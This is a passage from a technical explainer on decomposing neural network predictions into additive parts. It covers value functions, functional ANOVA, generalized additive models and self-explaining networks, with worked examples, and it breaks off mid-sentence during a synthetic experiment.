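# Decomposable models and approximations for explaining neural network predictions

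## What it means to split a prediction into parts

Decomposing a prediction means writing one output of a model as a sum of numbers and assigning each number to an input (such as a loan applicant's income), a group of inputs (such as a patch of an image), or a component inside the model. Neural networks are the main target because they often predict well but don't show how they reached their predictions. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods over the past decade, and two methods often decompose the same prediction differently. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace much of this disagreement to mathematical choices that users rarely see, and conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

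### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a chain of small arithmetic steps. Its basic unit, the artificial neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, then adds up the products and one more number, the bias. An activation function then transforms the total. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (Berzal, 2025) lists the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, among the usual choices. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

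*Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) follows the arithmetic through a cartoon network that sorts pictures of animals. Neurons in its hidden layer, the layer between input and output, hold values for paws, two legs and a head of hair. The weighted sums of these values are about 3.6 for "dog" and 19.5 for "human". Adding the biases, −5 for "dog" and −9 for "human", gives totals of about −1.4 and 10.5. ReLU then sets the negative dog total to 0 and leaves the human total unchanged.

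Activation functions make decomposition hard. If two neurons in a row have no activation function between them, and the first computes ux + a while the second multiplies that by w and adds b, the result is (wu)x + (wa + b), which is again one weight times x plus one bias. As Berzal points out, a single linear layer can replace any stack of linear layers. A network of only linear layers would already be a sum with one term per input, leaving little to explain. With a ReLU between the neurons, the amount one input adds can depend on whether the other inputs have raised the first neuron's sum above zero.

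A network that chooses among several classes produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Sarpong and Commey explain the logit of the chosen class, which is easier to decompose than its probability because the logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values, while the probability depends on the logits of all the classes.

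Anyone who has the weights can rerun every multiplication behind a prediction, but nobody chose those weights with a purpose in mind. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that developers design the rules of training, not the behaviours that emerge from it, and that the result is a dense web of connections that people cannot easily decipher. Large language models have billions of such parameters, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025). The full computation behind a prediction is therefore available, but it is far too long to serve as a reason for that prediction.

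### A network small enough to work by hand

The example network has three inputs and one hidden unit:

f(z) = 1 + 2z₁ + z₂ − z₃ + 4 ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1)

The hidden unit adds z₁ and z₂, each with a weight of 1, and a bias of −1. Its value reaches the output with a weight of 4. The three inputs also reach the output directly, with weights 2, 1 and −1, and the output has a bias of 1. If each input is either 0 or 1, the three inputs together form a mask, a list of ones and zeros that records which parts are present, and there are eight possible masks.

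| Mask (z₁z₂z₃) | Hidden unit | Output f(z) |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 |
| 010 | 0 | 2 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 8 |
| 101 | 0 | 2 |
| 011 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 7 |

The prediction to explain is 7, the model's output when all three parts are present (mask 111). The output is 1 when all three are absent, so together the parts have to account for a rise of 6.

On masks, the hidden unit equals the product z₁z₂, because it is 1 when z₁ and z₂ are both 1 and 0 otherwise. The two can differ on other inputs. At z₁ = z₂ = 0.5, for example, the hidden unit gives 0 and the product gives 0.25. The rise of 6 then consists of 2 from part 1, 1 from part 2, −1 from part 3, and an extra 4 that appears only when parts 1 and 2 are both present. The first three terms are effects, which depend on one part each, and the 4 is an interaction, which depends on two parts jointly.

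How much each part contributes depends on the order in which the parts are switched on. Starting from 000, switching on part 1 raises the output from 1 to 3, and then switching on part 2 raises it to 8, so part 1 seems to contribute 2 and part 2 seems to contribute 5. In the opposite order, the output goes from 1 to 2 to 8, so part 2 contributes 1 and part 1 contributes 6. Each part adds 4 more when it is switched on second. Nothing in the network favours one order over the other, so any division of this 4 between the parts is a convention. The best-known convention is the Shapley value, which averages each part's contribution over all orders.

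### Three routes to a sum

A part is whatever receives credit for a prediction. An attribution is one part's contribution to one prediction, expressed as a number. Contributions are measured against a baseline, which is either a reference input or the average prediction. Attributions satisfy completeness if they sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. Completeness constrains only this sum, which has to be 6 for the example network, so (2, 5, −1), (6, 1, −1) and (100, −93, −1) all satisfy it.

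One way to obtain a sum is to build a model that is one. In a decomposable model each term depends on few parts. The generalized additive model that Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, describe has a constant plus one function per input:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

and a richer version adds functions of pairs, such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂). Reading off the terms needs no further method. The price is that somebody has to train this model in place of an unrestricted network, and it has to predict well enough to be worth using.

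Another way is to leave the network unchanged and fit a simpler function to its outputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call the simpler function an explanation model. An explanation model fitted to the network's outputs is a surrogate. A local surrogate approximates the network near one input, and a global surrogate approximates it across all inputs. LIME, a widely used local method, fits a weighted linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of one input.

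The remaining way is to pass the output backwards through the network, layer by layer, using a rule for how each neuron divides what it receives among the neurons that feed it. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT work like this. The rule for relevance propagation conserves the total at every layer, and Sarpong and Commey note that completeness follows from it. Conservation does not determine how each neuron divides what it receives, and the methods differ in how they do this.

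Fitting and redistribution look unlike each other, yet Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, drawn from both, produce explanations of one form:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_M z_M

Here z is a mask, φ₀ is the baseline prediction and the other φ's are the attributions. The methods differ only in the values they give the φ's. No function of this form can fit the example network exactly. With three parts, g has four φ's and eight outputs to match, and no choice of values matches all eight, because a sum of single-part terms cannot produce the network's 4z₁z₂ term.

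### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how closely an explanation model's outputs match the network's on a stated set of inputs. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines it as the average loss between the two sets of predictions, so lower fidelity is better. Other papers use a score on which higher is better. Under either convention, readers need to know which inputs went into the average to interpret the number.

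The attributions (2, 5, −1) show why. They give the explanation model g(z) = 1 + 2z₁ + 5z₂ − z₃, which matches the network on all four masks where part 1 is present, including 111, the mask it is meant to explain. When part 1 is absent, g is wrong by 4 whenever part 2 is present. At 010, for example, g gives 6 and the network gives 2. The mean squared error is 0 on the masks with part 1, 8 on those without it, and 4 overall. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) gives the general identity that the total error equals the error inside the region being explained times the probability of landing there, plus the error outside times the probability of landing outside. A good explanation of one neighbourhood can therefore score badly on a broad test, and the neighbourhood alone is not enough to determine how badly.

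Adding the term 4z₁z₂ and lowering the weight on z₂ from 5 to 1 reduces the error to zero everywhere, but increases the number of non-constant terms from three to four. The number of non-zero terms is a common measure of complexity, used as a proxy for how hard an explanation is to read. Another measure is the depth of a decision tree.

How closely a surrogate matches a network is different from its accuracy, which is how well it predicts the true outcome. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) measured both on a dataset of medical insurance costs. He trained a small ReLU network on the data, a linear surrogate on the network's outputs, and an ordinary linear model on the true costs. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92, where R² is the share of variation that a model reproduces and 1 is perfect. Against the true costs, the network scored 0.87, the ordinary linear model 0.78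 and the surrogate 0.67. The ordinary linear model would therefore have been a better guide than the surrogate to what drives insurance costs.

Eshbaugh argues that the network's advantage lies in the part of its function that the linear surrogate misses. That explains a fall from 0.87 to 0.78, the level a linear model can reach, but the further fall to 0.67 must come from the network's errors. If the surrogate and the ordinary linear model are both least-squares fits on the same inputs, the difference between them is exactly the linear model fitted to those errors. A surrogate that does worse than the ordinary linear model has therefore copied a pattern in the errors, as a faithful explanation should. Eshbaugh gives one figure per model here, with no spread over repeated training runs, and the size of the gap may differ for other networks.

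For his second dataset, on Californian house prices, he trained on the middle 80% of the income range, then tested both within that range and on the richest tenth. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in both groups, but its typical error was well above the network's within the training range and below the network's among the richest tenth.

### What it means for a part to be absent

Asking how much income contributed to a prediction means asking what the output would have been without income. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing methods, local and global, all work by simulating the removal of features. But a network with three inputs needs a number for each and has no way to mark one as missing. Some methods avoid this problem by training a separate model for every subset of features, but this takes a lot of computation and explains a family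 of models instead of the one in use. The others need a value function, a rule v(S) that gives the network's output when only the parts in a set S are present.

Three value functions are common. In their definitions, x_S is the values of the present parts in the input being explained, A is the set of absent parts, and X is a random draw from the data.

- **Fixed reference:** v(S) = f(x_S, r_A). Each absent part takes a set value r, such as zero or the average.
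- **Marginal:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_A)]. The present parts stay as they are, the absent parts take values from randomly drawn data points, and v is the average output.
- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_A) | X_S = x_S]. The average runs only over data points that agree with the input on the present parts.

What counts as a neutral reference depends on the type of data. For text, *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) mentions replacing a missing word with a vector of zeros or a padding token. For images, LIME replaces a patch with the average of its neighbours. The choice of reference can change how much of the prediction is attributed to each part. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients, a method that follows the output along a straight line from the reference to the input, attributes half of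 the output to each part if the reference is (0, 0), but all of it to part 2 if the reference is (1, 0).

The example network shows all three value functions at work. Suppose that in the data z₁ is a fair coin flip, z₂ always equals z₁, and z₃ is a separate coin flip. For the input 111:

| Value function | No parts | Part 1 | Parts 1 and 2 | All parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference (zero) | 1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
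| Marginal | 4 | 5 | 7.5 | 7 |
| Conditional | 4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7 |

Adding part 2 after part 1 adds 5 with the fixed reference, 2.5 under the marginal rule and nothing under the conditional rule, because z₁ determines z₂ in this data. The marginal rule gives part 1 alone a value of 5, which is the average prediction over masks 100, 101, 110 and 111, but the first two masks never occur in the data. The baseline also depends on the rule. It is 1 with the fixed reference and 4, the average prediction, with the other two.

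The marginal and conditional rules agree when the features are independent, because knowing the present features then gives no information about the absent ones. If z₂ becomes an independent coin flip, both rows of the table become 3, 5, 7.5 and 7. Lundberg and Lee start from the conditional average and reach the marginal one by assuming independence. If the model is also linear, they can replace the average with a single evaluation that sets the absent features to their means. The example network is not linear, and this replacement fails for it. With independent coin flips, its average output is 3, but its output at the average input (½, ½, ½) is 2.

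Real features are seldom independent, and researchers disagree about which rule to prefer. The objection to the marginal rule, visible in the table, is that it runs the model on combinations of features unlike any in its training data. *shapr* (2025) says the output there "holds little practical relevance". Critics of the conditional rule object that it credits features the model never uses. For the function f(X₁, X₂) = X₁, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) points out that X₂ receives a non-zero attribution whenever it correlates with X₁. Covert and colleagues defend the conditional rule as the only one consistent with the standard axioms of probability. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* reports the causal reply that removing a feature is an intervention and should break its dependence on the others.

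In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional attributions should depend on their purpose. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. Marginal attributions gave body mass index zero, while conditional attributions gave it a share because it correlates with features the model uses. Crediting an unused feature would not help someone who has been refused a loan, because changing that feature would not change the model's prediction. On loan data, resetting the features ranked highest by marginal attribution lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than resetting those ranked highest by conditional attribution. This result was nearly guaranteed, because a feature's marginal attribution in a linear model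 is the amount the prediction changes when that feature is reset to its mean. The gene experiment is more informative. They simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, and ranking by conditional attribution recovered those 40 better than ranking by marginal attribution.

Chen and colleagues favour the marginal rule for most questions like the loan applicant's, which are about what a network computes. Using a fixed reference also ignores the dependence between features, and it needs no data. If the reference for the example network is zero, each absent part is an input of 0, and the eight outputs listed earlier are the entire value function.

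## Additive models and the decomposition of functions into effects

Any function of d inputs equals a constant, plus one term for each input, plus one term for each pair of inputs, and so on up to a term that depends on all d inputs at once:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…d(x₁, x₂, …, x_d)

Decomposing a function of three inputs into effects gives eight terms, and decomposing a function of d inputs gives 2ᵈ. An additive model keeps the constant and the single-input terms and drops the rest. How much it loses depends on what the dropped terms contain, which the form of the decomposition does not determine.

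### One function, many sums

The textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition* gives an absurd example with three features. The first feature's term is 2x₁ plus the number of shoes the reader owns, the other single-feature and pair terms are zero, and the three-feature term is the difference between the function and the other terms. These terms add up exactly to the function but are useless as an explanation of it.

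The example network has a less obvious version of the same problem. Its interaction 4z₁z₂ is an AND, since it needs both parts. But z₁z₂ equals z₁ + z₂ − OR(z₁, z₂), where OR is 1 when at least one of the two parts is present. The network on masks is therefore both of these:

f(z) = 1 + 2z₁ + z₂ − z₃ + 4z₁z₂

f(z) = 1 + 6z₁ + 5z₂ − z₃ − 4 OR(z₁, z₂)

Both agree on all eight masks, including 111, where they give 7. Parts 1 and 2 seem to reinforce each other in the first but overlap in the second, which has a penalty of 4 for having either. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, call such pairs contradictory models of one function. They show that continuous features have the same problem. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ appears to have two single-feature effects and an interaction, but it also equals (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) − 1, which has no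 single-feature effects.

### Conditions that leave one answer

The usual remedy is the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which goes back to work by Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. It requires every term except the constant to average zero over each of its own features while the others stay fixed. The shoes fail this test, because adding a constant to f₁ moves its average away from zero. If the features are independent, exactly one set of terms passes:

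f₀ = E[F(X)]

f₁(x₁) = E[F(X) | X₁ = x₁] − f₀

f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = E[F(X) | X₁ = x₁, X₂ = x₂] − f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂) − f₀

The higher terms follow the same pattern. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) gives all eight terms for three features. Each single-feature effect contains all the variation its feature can explain alone, and the interaction contains only the remainder. If the features are independent, the terms are also uncorrelated, so their variances sum to the function's variance.

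Here is the example network at 111, decomposed once from a reference of zero and once with all eight masks equally likely:

| Term | From zero | Averaged over masks | Variance over masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 3 | |
| Part 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Part 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Part 3 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Parts 1 and 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 7.5 |

The interaction shrinks from 4 to 1 because the averaged version moves most of it into the constant and the effects of parts 1 and 2. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) treats both columns as functional ANOVAs that differ in their value function. The first column uses a fixed reference, while the second uses the marginal or the conditional rule, which give the same result here because the masks make the parts independent.

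Lengerich and colleagues describe purification, a procedure that turns any version of a sum into the ANOVA version and is short enough to do by hand. It starts by writing the pair term as a table, which for 4z₁z₂ has 4 where both parts are present and 0 elsewhere. The row for z₁ = 1 averages 2, so 2 moves from that row into the effect of part 1, leaving −2 and 2. The columns now average −1 and 1, and moving those amounts into the effect of part 2 leaves 1 where the two parts agree and −1 where they differ. The averages of the effects then move into the constant. Starting from the OR version leads to the same table. One pass is enough when all combinations have equal weight, and with unequal weights the procedure converges in a few passes.

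The last column of the table gives the loss from dropping the interaction. The three effects have a combined variance of 6.5 out of 7.5, so the best purely additive model, g(z) = 4z₁ + 3z₂ − z₃, captures 86.7% of the variation in the network's output. It is wrong by exactly 1 on every mask. At 111, for example, it gives 6 where the network gives 7. Deleting the interaction from the zero-based version would instead give weights of 2, 1 and −1 and a much worse fit. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) compared four ways of making an additive explanation of a non-additive model and found that they treat the non-additive parts differently.

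Whether a function contains an interaction also depends on the scale of its output. The product x₁x₂ contains an interaction, but its logarithm, log x₁ + log x₂, does not. A classifier can therefore have an interaction in its probability and none in its logit.

Purification changed the effects that Lengerich and colleagues found in models of real data, without changing the models' predictions. In a boosted-tree model of Californian house prices (one that adds up many small decision trees), the raw interaction between latitude and longitude implied that the most expensive property was in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this ocean premium, which they traced to the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. They also modelled COMPAS, a score that courts use to predict reoffending, and found that the strength of the effects depended on the weights given to different combinations of features.

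### What correlation does to the terms

The formulas for f₁ and f₁₂ can give misleading results when features are correlated. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) works through a linear function of two normally distributed features. Suppose F = x₁ + x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. The average of x₂ at a given x₁ is x₁/2, so the first effect is 1.5x₁. Likewise, the second is 1.5x₂. For the terms to sum to F, the interaction term must be −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, even though F has no interaction. The variances of the three terms sum to 5.25, whereas the variance of F is 3.

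Averaging over x₂ as if it were independent of x₁ avoids this. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) builds a unique decomposition that way. A feature's effect plus the constant then equals its partial dependence plot, which shows the average output as that feature varies and the others keep their usual distribution. But this averaging has the marginal rule's problem with unrealistic combinations of features.

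In 2007 Giles Hooker proposed a functional ANOVA that avoids both problems. It weights each combination of features by its probability, so rare combinations have little influence, and it relaxes the conditions on the terms. An interaction between x₁ and x₂ must be uncorrelated with every function of x₁ alone and every function of x₂ alone, but the two single-feature effects may correlate with each other. Statisticians call this hierarchical orthogonality. For the function x₁ + x₂, the method returns the effects x₁ and x₂ with no interaction.

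This version has no simple general formula and needs the joint probability of all the features. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) argues that estimating this probability is problematic when there are many features. The terms also reflect both the function and the data. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) decomposed one function under four correlation patterns, and correlation gave single-feature effects curvature that the original function did not have.

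The same happens in the example network if parts 1 and 2 are each still present half the time but now agree on 80% of masks. The average output rises to 3.6. The interaction becomes 0.4 where the parts agree and −1.6 where they differ, so its variance falls from 1 to 0.64. The variances of the effects stay at 4, 2.25 and 0.25. These four variances add up to 7.14, but the output's variance is now 10.74. The other 3.6 comes from parts 1 and 2 varying together, and dividing it between them requires another convention. The best additive model still has weights of 4, 3 and −1, but it captures 94.0% of the variation instead of 86.7%. The network has not changed, so a high score for an additive model may reflect correlated data more than an additive function.

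### Models that stop at low order

The oldest model with only low-order terms is the generalized additive model, or GAM, which has one curve per feature. Backfitting, a classic way to train it, starts with flat curves and updates them one at a time. For each feature, it subtracts the other features' current contributions from the target and fits a smooth curve to what is left. It cycles through the features until the curves stop changing.

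The model's prediction is the sum of the constant and the height of each curve at the applicant's or patient's value. In a classifier this sum is usually a logit, so equal contributions can change the probability by different amounts. Adding 1 to a logit of −2 raises the probability from 12% to 27%, while adding 1 to a logit of 0 raises it from 50% to 73%.

GA2M adds terms for a limited number of feature pairs, each shown as a heat map next to the single-feature curves. The explainable boosting machine, from Microsoft, is a widely used implementation. It cycles through the features thousands of times. At each step it fits a small decision tree on one feature to the model's current errors and adds a fraction of that tree to the model. The trees for each feature sum to a step-shaped curve, which the model stores as a lookup table. The machine learns the pair terms only after the single-feature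 curves, from the errors that remain. Lengerich and colleagues explain that this order keeps the single-feature effects as strong as possible and stops the pair terms from absorbing them.

With 100 features there are 4,950 possible pairs, too many to fit in full, so the software screens them with a crude test. It cuts each of the two features once, which divides the data into four groups, and measures how much of the remaining error the four group averages explain. The best pairs enter the model, up to a number the user sets. In the example network, the error that remains after the additive fit is 1 when parts 1 and 2 agree and −1 when they differ. Grouping the masks by parts 1 and 2 explains all of this error, while grouping by parts 1 and 3 explains none because the errors cancel within every group. The test therefore picks parts 1 and 2, and adding that pair makes the model exact. *Meta-ANOVA*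 (2024) also screens interactions, but to turn a trained black-box model into a low-order sum.

Learning main effects and interactions in two stages does not separate them perfectly. When Lengerich and colleagues trained GA2M to predict deaths in intensive care, purification still considerably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. *pureGAM* (2022) imposes the purity conditions during training instead of afterwards.

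A neural additive model replaces each curve with a small neural network that takes only one feature as input. The model adds the networks' outputs, and gradient descent trains the networks jointly on the error of the sum. Plotting a network's output over its feature's range therefore shows everything the network does. A network cannot produce an interaction with another feature, however many layers it has.

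*Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to networks of related items, such as the molecules in a set of chemical reactions. In its model for classifying items, each feature still has its own curve, and an item's score is a weighted sum of its neighbours' curve values. The paper reports accuracy comparable to the leading unrestricted methods. Another small network, which takes whole items as input, sets the neighbours' weights, which are frozen after training. The sum is exact for these frozen weights, but it does not explain why one neighbour has more weight than another.

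### The asthma case

The best-known argument for additive models comes from medicine. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues fitted them to the records of pneumonia patients to predict who would die. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death than patients without it, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals knew of the danger and gave asthmatic patients faster and more intensive care, which brought their death rate below that of other patients. The model had learned a real pattern in the records, but a hospital that used its scores to decide which patients to send home would have withheld care from people whose good outcomes depended on it.

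A test score would not have exposed the problem, because test patients from the same hospitals received the same care, so the asthma term makes predictions on them more accurate. In his talk *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), Caruana asked whether a model trained on a million patients would be safe to use if its AUC on test data were 0.95. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.95 is very good. With an additive model, doctors can look at the asthma term, see that it has the wrong sign, and remove or change it. An unrestricted network could contain the same pattern, but doctors would have no single term to inspect.

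The case also shows that a readable term can mislead. A doctor who took the curve as a fact about the disease would conclude that asthma protects people. *FlagGAM* (2026), a later additive model for tabular data, warns that its rules may reflect bias or measurement artifacts and that users should not treat them as causal without expert validation.

### Correlated features and competing curves

Removing the asthma term and retraining might not remove the pattern. If the records also list inhaler prescriptions, the new model can lower its prediction by the same amount for patients who have them. Statisticians use the term concurvity when a combination of other features' curves can approximate one feature's curve. Several quite different sets of curves then fit the data about equally well.

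In the extreme case, where parts 1 and 2 of the example network are always present or absent together, 1 + 7z₁ − z₃ and 1 + 7z₂ − z₃ both match the network on every mask in the data. The first gives part 2 no effect, and the second gives part 1 no effect. Hierarchical orthogonality doesn't help, because it determines how the output is divided between effects and interactions, and neither model has an interaction. If the correlation is slightly less than perfect, there is a single best answer, but changing a few data points can switch it from one version to the other. Some researchers add a training penalty for correlation between the features' contributions. The penalty makes the curves more stable by selecting one of the candidates, but it doesn't show that the selected one is closer to the truth.

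### An exact decomposition for categorical features

*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute Hooker's decomposition exactly when every feature takes a limited number of values. The method builds every term from simple blocks. For two yes/no features, the block for the pair is 1/p where the features agree and −1/p where they differ, where p is the probability of that combination. Multiplying each value by its probability gives 1 or −1, so the block averages to zero in every row and column of the two-by-two table, as hierarchical orthogonality requires. In the earlier example, where parts 1 and 2 agree on 80% of masks, each agreeing combination has a probability of 0.4 and each differing one 0.1. The block is therefore 2.5 where the parts agree and −10 where they differ, and multiplying it by 0.16 gives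 the interaction of 0.4 and −1.6. The method finds the multipliers for all the blocks by solving one system of linear equations.

If every combination of values can occur, the decomposition is unique. The complete calculation took 54 seconds on a dataset with 12,960 combinations, and it becomes impractical much beyond that size. In most real tables, though, the great majority of combinations never appear, so many decompositions fit equally well. Ferrere and colleagues choose among them by adding blocks in order, starting with single features, and skipping any block that earlier ones can reproduce. They describe the ambiguity as a property of the data that affects any additive model of sparse categorical features. A follow-up, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026), gives explicit building blocks for dependent features beyond the categorical case, with multipliers that must be estimated from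 data.

The method also measures how close to additive a trained model is. Ferrere and colleagues applied it to models trained on five datasets:

| Dataset | Features | R² of single-feature terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms (edible or poisonous) | 22 | about 1 |
| Handwritten digits, black and white | 784 | 0.54 |
| Connect-4 positions | 42 | 0.45 |
| Dota 2 matches | 113 | 0.36 |
| Poker hands | 10 | 0.003 |

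These figures measure fidelity to the trained model, and they span nearly the whole scale. A mushroom's odour strongly indicates whether it is poisonous, so separate effects are enough. The value of a poker hand depends on whether its cards match, and a single card gives almost no information about that.

### Accuracy against unrestricted models

The broadest comparison is *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review of 143 papers and 430 real-world datasets. Neither GAMs nor neural networks were consistently better on the three most commonly reported measures (typical error, R² and AUC). Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more features, though their advantage narrowed over time. GAMs compared most favourably on small datasets. These results depend on how the original studies were done, including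 how thoroughly each model was tuned.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that boosted decision trees generally outperform deep networks on tabular data. Consistent with this, XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, beat a standard neural network on six of the seven datasets in *XNNTab* (2025). GAMs could therefore match neural networks and still perform worse than the best available model.

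*XNNTab* also includes logistic regression, an additive model whose curves are all straight lines. It compares models by macro F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over the classes. Logistic regression came within 0.04 of XGBoost on three datasets and fell short by 0.15 to 0.62 on the other four. It scored 0.358 on the CA dataset, against XGBoost's 0.974, but its 0.701 on CR slightly beat the neural network's 0.693. The comparison has no additive model with flexible curves, so the large gaps combine the loss from straight lines, which a GAM would recover, with the loss from missing interactions, which it would not.

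For a table with a few dozen meaningful columns and a few thousand rows, an additive model with some pairwise terms is a reasonable first choice. It may lose little or no accuracy, although researchers still dispute how generally this holds. Across the results, additive models have difficulty when the outcome depends on combinations of many features, as with poker hands, and no choice of curves fixes this.

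### Images, text and raw signals

Additive models do badly on images because a single pixel has no fixed meaning. A dark pixel in the middle of a photograph may belong to a cat or to the wall behind it, and shifting the picture slightly changes the role of every pixel. The handwritten digits in the table are an unusually easy case because they are black and white and roughly centred, yet the single-pixel terms captured only 0.54 of the variation in one network's probability for the digit 3. A model with 10,000 terms, including interactions between neighbouring pixels, captured 0.86. Some of that increase may come from the extra flexibility alone, because 10,000 adjustable numbers fitted to 60,000 images would reproduce about a sixth of the variation in pure noise. Adding all pairs of pixels isn't practical for ordinary pictures, since a 224 by 224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs.

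An additive model over words must give "good" the same contribution in "good" and in "not good". Adding a pair term for "not" and "good" corrects that phrase but not "not very good" or "hardly good", and there is no obvious limit to how many such terms would be needed.

Sound recordings are even harder for additive models, because pitch depends entirely on how the samples relate to one another. Suppose two tones have equal loudness but different pitch, and each starts at a random point in its cycle. Any single sample has the same distribution for both tones, so any sum of single-sample terms has the same average for both. An additive model can tell the tones apart only if an earlier step has turned the samples into features such as frequencies, and its curves then explain the prediction in terms of those features.

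## Deep networks built so that their output is a sum of contributions

Additive models have trouble with images and sound. A deep network can avoid this by processing the context first and making only the last step a sum. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) sorts networks with built-in explanations into five families, based on attributions, functions, concepts, prototypes and rules. In designs that end in a sum, the terms add up to the prediction exactly, but a deep network still computes either the weights or the quantities they multiply, and that part is as hard to interpret as before.

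### Weights that change with the input

A linear model uses the same weights for every input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, let a neural network produce new weights for every input:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θ_k(x)h_k(x)

The θ's are the weights, and the h's are the quantities they multiply. For tabular data, each h is one of the features. For images, another network compresses each image into a few learned concepts, and users see each concept as the training images that activate it most strongly.

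Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that, without further constraints, such a model is nearly as powerful as any deep network and no easier to interpret. They therefore add a training penalty, which for raw features is the size of ∇f(x) − θ(x), where the gradient ∇f(x) gives how fast the output changes as each feature changes. If the penalty is small, the model behaves near x like the linear model with weights θ(x).

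The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly in their tests. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at the strongest setting, although most networks do well on these digits. On COMPAS data, the model scored 82.0%, against 78.5% for logistic regression, whose weights are fixed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it reached 78.6%, which they describe as on par for networks of that size.

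Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, use a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another model. It takes one row of a table and returns an intercept and one weight per feature. The prediction is the intercept plus the sum of each feature's value times its weight, and each product is that feature's attribution. For several classes, the hypernetwork returns a set of weights for each class, and the sums are logits. One pass through the network gives both the prediction and its explanation.

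Kadra and colleagues compared the mesomorphic network with TabResNet, an unrestricted network of nearly the same architecture, and CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, on 35 classification datasets. They found no statistically significant difference in AUC between the mesomorphic network and either model. Neural additive models did significantly worse. The published scores at default settings average about 0.003 lower for the mesomorphic network than for TabResNet and 0.010 lower than for CatBoost. The largest gaps on a single dataset were 0.030 and 0.078, respectively.

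### Many weights for one prediction

Those results say little about whether the weights are right. Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, show why with a target that really is linear, y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. The weights b₁ and b₂ predict it perfectly, but so do these:

w₁ = (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)/x₁ and w₂ = 0

With b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 3, the target at the input (2, 4) is 14. The correct weights give contributions of 2 and 12, while the alternative weights, 7 and 0, give contributions of 14 and 0. Both add up to the target, so training on prediction error does not favor either set of weights. An ordinary linear model does not have this problem, because one pair of weights has to fit every row.

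Mesomorphic networks replace the gradient penalty of 2018 with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which is meant to keep most weights near zero. Hammer and colleagues argue that this makes matters worse. In the example, the correct weights give a penalty of 1 + 3 = 4. Putting the whole prediction on feature 1 gives a penalty of 7, but putting it on feature 2 gives only 3.5, which is smaller than the penalty for the correct weights. The penalty is always smallest when the whole prediction is on the feature with the largest absolute value, where the intercept counts as a feature whose value is 1.

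Their synthetic experiment shows this happening. The target was 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus a little noise, and they read off the weights at one test point, where x₁ was −0.095 and x₂ was −0.333:
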